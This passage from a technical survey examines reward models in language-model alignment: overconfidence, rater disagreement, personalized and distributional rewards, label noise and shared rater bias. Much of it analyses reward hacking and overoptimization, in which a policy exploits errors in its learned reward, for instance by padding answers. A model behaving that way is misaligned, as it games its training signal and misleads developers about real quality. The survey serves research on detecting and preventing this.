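Another reason to distrust a reward model is that the standard loss encourages overconfidence. Widening the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers still lowers the loss slightly, even when the gap is already large. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that reward models widen the gap mainly by increasing the magnitude of the hidden-state vectors from which the last layer computes the score. These magnitudes varied more as training went on, and they behaved differently on unfamiliar text.

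Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a term to the loss:

λ · (average of all scores in the training batch)².

They intend this to restrain extreme scores, but the formula penalizes only the average score, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero and incurs no penalty. The gradient they derive pushes each score back in proportion to its size, which would be correct for a different penalty, one on the average of the squared scores. Their measurements do show that the internal numbers vary less after training with the method, but the stated mechanism does not explain why.

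Hong and colleagues tested the method with another gold reward model. An ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on new prompts, but fell to 0.587 when the answers also came from language models absent from its training data. The regularized models agreed most closely with the gold model in both settings. During reinforcement learning, the gold score stopped improving halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the regularized one.

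The results on RM-Bench, with an 8-billion-parameter model and no gold model, are more ambiguous.

| Weight of the penalty | Hard questions | Normal questions | Easy questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rose where the style of the answers was misleading and fell on the easy questions, where style favors the right answer. This looks more like a weaker preference for style than a better measure of quality. It could still help in training a policy, since a policy can easily exploit a preference for style. A small Qwen policy trained with the 0.001 version wrote answers averaging 1,337 characters instead of 2,180, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0% instead of 8.4%.

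### The cost of caution

Reward models also disagree about good answers that are unlike their training data. Suppose an unusual but excellent answer to the Seattle question gets scores of 5.0, 1.5, 4.5, 2.0 and 4.5. Its mean of 3.5 is well above the plain answer's 2.0, but its lowest score is 1.5, so the worst-case rule picks the plain answer. Under the penalized mean, the unusual answer wins at λ = 0.5, by 2.45 to 1.99, but the plain answer wins at λ = 1, by 1.98 to 1.40. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone which λ is right, because an exploit and an unusually good answer can produce the same disagreement.

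Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked, and they acknowledge that the worst-case rule can reduce performance. But they measured the average gold score, which would barely change if a few excellent answers were lost. Performance probably suffers most on unusual requests, for which the preference data contain few similar comparisons.

Asking a rater to compare the answers on which the models disagree would be less wasteful. The new labels raise an unusual answer's score if it is good and correct the error if it is an exploit. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed throughout policy training, and left open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining the models on new labels.

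Disagreement between reward models is also different from disagreement between raters. Suppose half of all raters prefer a practical reply to a personal problem and half prefer a sympathetic one. Given enough comparisons, all five reward models would learn to score the two replies equally. The models would agree with each other, so the variance penalty would be close to zero, even though either reply would disappoint half the raters.

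## The case that disagreement is information, not error

When half the raters prefer the practical reply and half prefer the sympathetic one, equal scores misrepresent every rater's preference. They would be accurate if every rater found the two replies equally good.

When users disagree unevenly, training can almost eliminate the reply that the minority prefers. Suppose 70% of users want a direct answer to a vague question and 30% want the assistant to ask what they mean. Each label is right for the person who gave it. The ordinary loss gives the direct answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the starting policy gives each reply half the time, training with a KL weight of 1 produces a 70–30 mix. With a weight of 0.1, the policy gives the direct answer more than 99.9% of the time.

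Denoising makes this worse. A correction for a flip rate of 0.3 would infer that attentive raters always want the direct answer, and a filter that drops labels against the prevailing pattern would remove the minority before training starts. Models of rater reliability have a similar problem. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues describes a common version, in which rater j chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability

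σ(kⱼ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

Here kⱼ is the rater's reliability and r is the same for everyone. A careful rater who always prefers the clarifying question gets a low or negative kⱼ, because the formula cannot represent a different taste.

Some disagreement has causes other than carelessness. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement over the safety of mental health chatbots to their different professional frameworks. It also cites the DICES dataset, in which demographic factors predicted how raters disagreed about safety.

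### The voting rule inside a reward model

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it.

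| Raters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | B, C, A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted win rates against the others have the same sum as its actual win rates. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a total of 1.4. The scores that match these totals put B about 0.31 above A, so the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although the actual rate is 40%.

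The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real datasets often contain only two answers per prompt, so the theorem applies to them only loosely.

B may be a reasonable winner, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. The stronger objection is that nobody chose this rule, and that its result depends on which other answers raters happened to see, since A would have won without C.

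Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the 20% who need it and −1 for everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it loses 80% of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also caution that favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

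### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance of choosing y₁ over y₂ is

Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides people will sometimes beat excellent answers and sometimes lose to poor ones, and a large s accounts for both. Another version assigns probabilities to a set of fixed reward levels. Ensembles measure uncertainty that comes from limited data, but this spread can remain however many comparisons the developer collects.

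A developer can then rank answers by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is −1.83 and the refusal's is −1.16, so the refusal ranks higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained reward models on the mixture without recording which criterion applied, then checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

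| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

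The improvement came from ranking answers by the low percentile, and learning a distribution did not help by itself. The method did detect when helpfulness and harmlessness data were mixed. In the version with means and deviations, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for both together. The experiment scored existing answers and did not train a policy, so it doesn't show whether the low-percentile score would stay reliable when a policy is optimized against it.

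Judging a response by the 1st percentile of its estimated rewards is suitably cautious for harmful requests, but this caution can hurt the minority that the approach is meant to protect. For example, users also disagree about whether they want information about Pell Grants. The 1st percentile for a response containing that information reflects the users who don't want it, so a cautious system could withhold it from those who do.

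The learned spread is also hard to interpret because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They fix the scale by asking whether each answer passes a low and a high quality threshold. For example, if 84% of judgments put an answer above a low threshold of 0 and 50% put it above a high threshold of 1, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets with divided raters. But their threshold labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so the learned spread may not measure how much people differ.

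### Separate rewards for raters and groups

Another approach gives each rater a personal reward. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) have all raters share a few basic reward functions R₁ to R_K, while rater u has personal weights:

rᵤ(x, y) = wᵤ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵤ_K R_K(x, y).

One reward function might favor detail and another warmth. To model a new rater, the developer only has to estimate how much weight that rater gives each function, which can be done from a few comparisons.

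On Reddit summaries, with 100 training comparisons per rater, LoRe predicted 65.6% of held-out choices and a single pooled reward predicted 60.0%. With 150 comparisons per rater, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%, so LoRe's lead halved. On PRISM, which had fewer than four training comparisons per rater, LoRe reached 71.0% and the pooled reward 62.5%.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the chosen answer from its punctuation. When they fixed the bug, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. After corresponding with the LoRe team, they attribute the higher published accuracies to the bug.

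Eldagla and colleagues then split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They tested this on 200 raters from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model beat the pretrained reward model by 3.0 points, but removing all the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 point. For new raters, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

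The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. For 60 simulated raters who were given different tastes, a single reward predicted 52.2% of choices and personal rewards predicted 91.1%. Differences between the real raters may therefore be weak, or the model's features may not capture them. Those features came from a reward model trained to give one score for everyone, and that training may have discarded much of what distinguishes people.

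Results for groups are also mixed. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, where two raters from each group judged every pair. The groups' majority labels differed on 29.8% of comparisons, but the ranking of the six language models stayed the same. With only two raters per group, ordinary inconsistency could explain many of these differences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. It recovered the right labels better than traditional aggregation on synthetic data with such disagreements.

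Even a good model of personal taste would learn that some users like being told their false beliefs are true, and would reward the policy for telling them so.

### Careless, unsettled and strategic labels

Ghafouri and colleagues object that researchers should establish that a preference exists before they preserve it. They classified 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 cases, they judged the content too routine to support any real preference. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot, as when one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. They attributed only one case to a genuine opinion that had not yet settled. The sample contains only inconsistent scores, so it doesn't show how common these problems are in the full dataset.

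Safety judgments can be just as unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a similar request worded differently. A personal reward model fitted to these scores would learn to respond to differences in wording.

Raters may also misreport what they want. In the Borda example, if more than a third of A's supporters chose C over B, against their real opinion, B's score would fall below 1.2 and A would win. These labels are false, but they come from attentive people who would give the same labels again.

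### What more data from each rater can identify

One anonymous label per comparison is not enough to tell which kind of disagreement a dataset contains. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that a 50–50 split could come from raters who each waver between the answers, from two halves that firmly prefer different answers, or from raters who are indifferent and choose only because the form requires it. A developer should average out the wavering, personalize for firm preferences, and ask for more information when raters are indifferent.

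Asking the same people again reveals firm tastes. If τ measures lasting differences between raters, from 0 for none to 1 for an even and completely firm split, then

disagreement between two raters − disagreement of one rater with themselves = τ/2.

Suppose 60% of choices favor one answer, so two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If each rater also changes their own answer 48% of the time when asked again, τ is 0 and the raters have no lasting differences in taste. If no one ever changes their answer, τ is 0.96. Repeated labels alone can't distinguish indifference from wavering, but letting raters decline to choose reveals indifference.

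The formula assumes that the second choice is a fresh judgment. People who remember their first choice may repeat it, which makes a passing impression look like a stable preference. Consistent labels can also be wrong.

The data requirements are large. In the simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, each comparison had 512 ordinary labels, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels that allowed abstention. Developers could realistically collect repeats only on a small sample and apply the result to similar comparisons.

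If a dataset records who gave each rating, researchers can check whether someone who wants sympathy in one conversation also wants it in others. PRISM records this, but no two people in it judge the same item, so differences between its raters are hard to separate from differences between their conversations.

Response times could show how strongly raters feel without identifying them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which people decide faster when one option is much better for them. Giving fast choices more weight recovers the average preference, even from one choice per anonymous rater. In the Pell Grant example, the students who need the information would choose it quickly and the others would reject it slowly. The method assumes that all raters need the same amount of evidence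 before deciding. Its test on real people used choices between earlier and later rewards, which take much less reading than choices between two chatbot answers.

Asking raters for their reasons can help separate mistakes from tastes. If a rater says the longer answer gives the wrong dose of a drug, someone can check that claim, whereas a rater who finds the answer tiring is expressing a taste. Reasons can also show that one rater took "helpful" to mean informative and another took it to mean supportive. Repeated labels from the same raters would not show this difference, because each rater is consistent.

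*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of open reward models, links this problem to reward hacking. In initial experiments, mixing comparisons with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on incidental cues such as text format. Writing down what each comparison was meant to judge improved the labels from AI judges and helped the developers separate conflicting preferences.

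## Do random label errors cause reward hacking?

Pan and colleagues give a common explanation of how label errors lead to reward hacking, which is that reward models memorize the wrong labels and policies then exploit the resulting errors in the reward. But overoptimization also happens with error-free labels, so label errors can't be its only cause. They may cause some of it, or they may only make the reward less informative, in which case training would improve answers less but wouldn't make them worse.

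### Why ordinary error only wastes effort

Suppose an answer's true quality V and the error X in its score are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution. A developer draws 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, V + X. The winning score averages 3.55. Because quality and error have the same distribution, each contributes half of that on average, so the winner's true quality averages 1.77. It would average 2.51 if the scores had no error.

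The error reduces the gain by 29% at any number of draws. The developer needs about 3,000 draws with these scores to match 100 draws with perfect scores, but more draws always help. The table compares this error with another kind, a 20-point bonus that one answer in 1,000 receives regardless of quality.

| Draws | True quality, no error | True quality, normal error | True quality, rare large error |
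|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

The rare error has the smaller variance (0.4 against 1), yet it makes best-of-1,000 worse than best-of-10. Once the draws include an answer with the bonus, best-of-n picks that answer whatever its quality. With 10,000 draws, about ten answers have the bonus, and quality starts to recover because best-of-n picks the best of those ten. Independent error can therefore cause true overoptimization if it is occasionally very large.

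These calculations concern errors in scores. Errors in labels affect scores only through training, which can average them out. Aouad and colleagues prove that such averaging can work for Bradley–Terry noise. Their method compares each of m answers once with every other answer and scores it by the share of comparisons it wins. As m grows, the true quality of the top-scoring answer approaches that of the best answer. Noise reduces the gain they can guarantee from a limited number of comparisons, but the gain still grows at the same rate as it would without noise.

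In their experiment, the predicted curve fitted the peak gold scores almost as well with noisy labels as with clean ones, even though the noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. This supports the predicted growth rate, but peak scores don't measure how quickly quality falls after the peak. Bradley–Terry noise also mostly flips labels on close comparisons, where a wrong label matters least.

### Heavy-tailed error

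*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when rare, large errors make optimization fail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Kwa et al. prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

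For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. A policy that gives answers with rewards above 1,000 just 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the original policy, raises the average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With normally distributed rewards of variance 1, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of 50.

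If the heavy tail comes from error and true quality is light-tailed, the high-reward policy's true quality approaches a value no better than the starting policy's. This result doesn't require error and quality to be independent, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them.

They also prove that true quality rises without limit as the developer lowers the KL penalty β, provided that error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution. This is because the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the probability of an answer with quality V and error X by e^(V/β) · e^(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of quality. If V and X are both standard normal, average quality is 1/β with or without error, though the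 error doubles the KL divergence needed to reach it.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores from two public reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a Llama chat model, but were harder to classify on random token strings. An automated search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best string it found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These tests measured the scores themselves rather than the errors in them, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

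Random label flips at a constant rate are unlikely to cause heavy tails. They shrink and cap the learned score gaps between answers, which should make extreme scores rarer.

Light-tailed error can still reverse the gain if it depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and scores are exact, except that middling answers, with quality between −1 and 1, are scored with normal error that has mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. Answers scoring above 1 then have an average quality of 0.74, those above 2 average 0.57, and those above 4 average only 0.32, because nearly all the highest scorers are middling answers with large positive errors. At extreme thresholds the average rises toward 1, not to 0 as the paper states. Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization in the 2022 gold-model experiments to some dependence between error and quality.

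### When flips survive training

Random flips can produce this kind of dependence when the data cover some answers much better than others. Suppose a dataset compares each of 100 kinds of bad answer with the same standard answer four times, and attentive raters would pick the bad answer 10% of the time. Each kind then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning all four comparisons, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 1%.

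If a quarter of the labels flip, bad answers win 30% of their comparisons, and the chance that at least one kind of bad answer wins every comparison rises to 56%. A flexible reward model may score that kind highly, and a policy trained on the scores may learn to produce it. With 40 comparisons of each kind, a kind of bad answer would almost never win as many as 70% of them, the rate at which excellent answers win after the flips. Random flips can therefore create reward errors for a policy to exploit, but only where there are too few comparisons to average the flips out.

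*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) develops a theory in which reward hacking in methods such as DPO comes from statistical fluctuations where the data only partly cover the possible answers. Training can worsen coverage by moving the policy toward answers that the starting policy rarely gave and raters rarely compared.

A reward model could memorize flipped labels even where data are plentiful. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. For every comparison, they measured how much better the models trained on it predicted the recorded choice than the models not trained on it. Large differences were rare. Most of the memorization was of easy comparisons, in which people strongly preferred one answer, rather than difficult ones.

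The training loss for PRISM used the strength of each rater's preference, which may explain part of this result, but the pattern was the same for Community Alignment, where the loss did not use preference strength. On PRISM, the models also memorized cases in which a rater preferred an answer from a generally unpopular chatbot. Some of those labels may be mistakes, but Verhoeven and colleagues did not add known errors, so they could not distinguish mistakes from unusual tastes.

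*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives clearer evidence of memorization, though its rewards came from checking answers to reasoning problems instead of from a learned reward model. For some of the 2,048 training problems, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had memorized the wrong answers. Qwen models still generalized when almost all the answers were wrong. Each wrong answer rewarded a mistake the model already tended to make, so these errors were not random.

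### A less accurate reward model

Papers on noisy labels often don't distinguish overoptimization from two other outcomes. In overoptimization, the policy improves and then gets worse while its score from the reward model keeps rising. Noisy labels may also make the reward model rank answers less accurately or make the policy improve less.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured the first. Their method uses the seven-level ratings in HelpSteer2, which run from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and learns where the boundaries between levels lie on the reward scale. To stress-test it, they replaced some of the ratings with random levels and trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on the altered data. When a pair has a clear preference, a random level reverses it only three times in seven, so the share of reversed labels is lower than the share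 replaced.

| Ratings replaced | Ratings reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With half the ratings replaced, RewardBench accuracy fell by 8.6 points and RM-Bench accuracy by 2.5. The model failed completely only when every rating was random. Small differences in these scores mean little. For example, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell to 61.9% with half the ratings replaced but was 72.4% with three quarters replaced.

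In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved ratings one level up or down with equal probability. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every rating. The moves were random in direction and could never reverse a preference. For example, "slightly better" could become a tie or "better", but not "slightly worse". So although they describe the result as robustness to systematic errors, it provides little evidence about raters who all err in the same direction.

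The theory by Im and Li helps to explain why accuracy holds up so well. Let γ measure how tightly each of their two clusters of examples is concentrated, d the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation and N the number of comparisons. With well-separated clusters and early stopping, the model very probably misranks at most a fraction

c · exp( −dγ² / [5(2 + γ)] )

of new pairs, for any flip rate up to

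½ − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N),

where c and C are constants. The first formula doesn't contain the flip rate, so below the limit more flips don't weaken the guarantee. The theorem doesn't give a value for C. If C were 1, then with 10,000 comparisons the limit would be 41% for γ = 1 and 23% for γ = 0.25. Near a flip rate of one half, the average error rises in almost a straight line to 50%.

The separation between clusters depends on the model as well as the data. For the trait "desire to remove safety precautions", the distance between the cluster centers was 3.3 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 5.1 in an 8-billion-parameter one and 7.2 in that larger model's instruction-tuned version. The models with greater separation were also more resistant to flipped labels. But the guarantee covers only new pairs from the same source as the training data, and optimization produces answers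 that don't come from that source.

### A smaller gain

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label errors affect the policy. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model by DPO, on Reddit summaries and on helpfulness dialogues. An 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled pairs of the T5 model's own answers, and the researchers then added three kinds of error: random flips, Bradley–Terry randomness, and normally distributed error in the gold scores. They counted how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's.

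Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The three kinds of error did similar harm at the same noise rate. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and it made the policy worse than its starting point only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The steep drop near 50% is roughly what lost information would produce. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule for random flips, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,600 clean ones at a flip rate of 30%, 400 at 40%, 100 at 45% and none at 50%.

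A heavier KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate. More dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting, did significant harm. If noise had caused overoptimization, pushing the policies past their best point, the heavier KL penalty should have helped. Its failure is therefore some evidence that these policies suffered from a weak signal instead. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Gao, Alon and Metzler compared finished policies and did not track the learned and gold rewards during training.

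Dropping the closest pairs helped against Bradley–Terry randomness and normal score error, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against random flips, which are as common among clear comparisons as among close ones. The filter used the gold model's scores to decide which pairs were close, so a developer without a gold model should expect a smaller benefit.

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) came closer to testing reward hacking. Wu swapped up to half the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the result. Wu then used these models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels.

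The gain in the judge's score from selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, while every corrupted model's own score kept rising with n. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization that mirrors overoptimization. But best-of-n raises even a meaningless score, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. At 50% corruption, selection did not improve the judge's score, but it did not lower it either.

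The test was unlikely to detect a fall. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2, and the judge was trained on HH-RLHF's original labels, so it probably shared some of the corrupted models' errors.

In Wu's reward models, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy hardly changed, staying above 61% for the smaller model with up to 30% of labels wrong. Wu concludes that accuracy hides the damage, but smaller gaps are the expected effect of flipped labels and do no harm to best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. It is more worrying that the smaller model's preference differed from that of the same model trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs with 10% of labels swapped, and on 20% with 30% swapped.

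### Evidence of overoptimization

Flipped labels could increase reward hacking indirectly by changing which features a reward model relies on. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped, then fell to 0.15 with 50% swapped. Wu's headline figure of 0.39 for 50% is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with these numbers. A plausible reason for the initial rise is that length differs in almost every comparison, so its effect survives the noise, while rarer signs of quality get lost.

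The ordinal-feedback test contains a similar hint. With half the ratings replaced, accuracy fell from 41.8% to 34.6% on the RM-Bench questions where style is misleading, and rose from 86.2% to 88.6% where style favors the right answer. The pattern did not continue with 75% replaced, when accuracy on the easier questions fell sharply. Neither study trained a policy to see whether it would exploit these cues.

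The most direct evidence that flips worsen overoptimization remains the ensemble experiment by Coste and colleagues, where the plain mean of five reward models overoptimized when 25% of the labels were wrong. But the clean and noisy datasets were the same size, so the noisy one contained less information. By the same rule as before, a dataset with 25% of its labels flipped contains about as much information as a clean dataset a quarter of its size. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that overoptimization starts earlier with smaller clean datasets. The extra overoptimization could therefore come from anything that makes a reward model less accurate.

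An experiment could separate these explanations by matching the reward models on accuracy. For instance, researchers could train one group on 100,000 comparisons with 25% of the labels flipped, and another on about 25,000 clean comparisons, adjusting the second number until both groups rank clean test pairs equally well. They would then optimize policies against each group until well past the peak in gold score, with several random seeds, and plot that score against KL divergence. The two curves should match if flips only waste data, but the curve for the flipped-label group should peak earlier or fall further if flips leave particular errors to exploit. Repeating the test with reward models trained for one pass over the data and for many would show how much the result depends on memorization.

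A second test would flip a different random set of labels in the same comparisons and train a new reward model. An answer that scored high because of the first set of flips should score lower under the new reward model, while one that scored high because of a shared bias or a gap in the data should score high under both. Coste and colleagues could not make this comparison because their five reward models were all trained on the same wrong labels. Aouad and colleagues already have most of what the test needs, including a large gold model and 8,192 answers to each test prompt. They would need to add flips at a constant rate and keep measuring the gold score after it peaks.

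## Can methods built for random error resist a shared bias?

Corrections for randomly flipped labels rely on the better answer still winning most of its comparisons. A bias that raters share can make the worse answer win most of them, and the correction then strengthens the wrong ranking.

Suppose a 100-word answer has a quality of 1.0 and a padded 400-word answer has a quality of 0.5. Raters respond to quality plus b times length, where b is 0.3 per 100 words, so they choose as if the rewards were 1.3 and 1.7. A fifth of the labels then flip at random. The last column of the table assumes a policy that starts by giving both answers equally often and trains with a KL weight of 0.1.

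| Basis for the reward | Padded answer wins | Its lead in reward | Policy gives padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | 38% | −0.50 | 0.7% |
| Raters' choices | 60% | 0.40 | 98% |
| Choices after 20% flips | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| Flipped choices, corrected | 60% | 0.40 | 98% |

As intended, the correction recovers the reward behind the raters' choices. That reward includes the bonus for length, so the policy gets worse on this prompt. The correction also restores real quality gaps, and it may still help on prompts where length doesn't decide the outcome.

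Assuming a different flip rate would not help. Honest judgments of quality would give the padded answer a 60% win rate only if about 90% of the labels had flipped, and these corrections assume a flip rate below 50%.

Choices alone can't show whether raters overvalue length or length is worth that much. For any number c, a reward of quality plus c times length, combined with a rater bias of b − c toward length, predicts the same choices. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove a version of this in *BA-DPO* for features that an answer either has or lacks, and show that knowing who made each label solves only part of the problem. Suppose three raters have length biases of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Biases of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 fit equally well if the reward for length rises by 0.3. With enough overlap in the pairs they judge, the data can show how the raters' biases differ, but not their average bias, which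 is the part a policy can learn.

### Clean labels and doubtful labels

Carefully checked labels can settle the question if the checkers are free of the bias. In the example, unbiased checkers would favor the short answer by 0.5, while ordinary raters favor the padded one by 0.4. The difference of 0.9 over 300 words gives the correct bias of 0.3 per 100 words. But if the checkers also have a bias of 0.2 per 100 words, the comparison reveals only the other 0.1. Subtracting this smaller estimate from the reward still leaves the padded answer ahead.

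The experiments on CleanRM don't test this case, because Pan and colleagues treated the datasets' original ratings as correct. Any bias in those ratings therefore counted as correct in both the clean set and the final test.

Methods that look for individual wrong labels face a further risk. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, which replaces 1 − ε in the older loss for random responses. The method treats a label as correct when w is 1, ignores it when w is one half, and reverses it when w is 0. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1, but the penalty for a full reversal is limited, so the method can reverse labels that strongly contradict the model.

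Reversing all the model's preferences and replacing each w with 1 − w leaves the probability of every recorded choice unchanged. To choose between the two interpretations, Luo and colleagues start from an ordinary DPO model, assuming that most labels are reliable. They prove that their method can recover the right preferences even when a fixed share of labels flips and the flips depend on the answers' features. The proof is for a simplified linear model with increasingly clear preferences, and it requires the initial fit to point in the correct direction. A strong shared bias can break that condition. Labels from raters who resisted the bias then look wrong, and the method may reverse them.

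In the language-model experiments, the method's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on clean labels. This is good evidence that the method handles wrong labels when the prevailing pattern is right, but not that it can handle a shared bias, which makes the pattern itself wrong.

### Ensembles with different pretraining

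An ensemble might resist a shared bias if its members learned different things from the same labels. To test how much variety helps, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

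Two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering HH-RLHF helpfulness prompts, used human preference data. The third task was to write news summaries consistent with the source article. Its reward models learned from examples labeled for whether one text follows from another, not from human preferences between answers.

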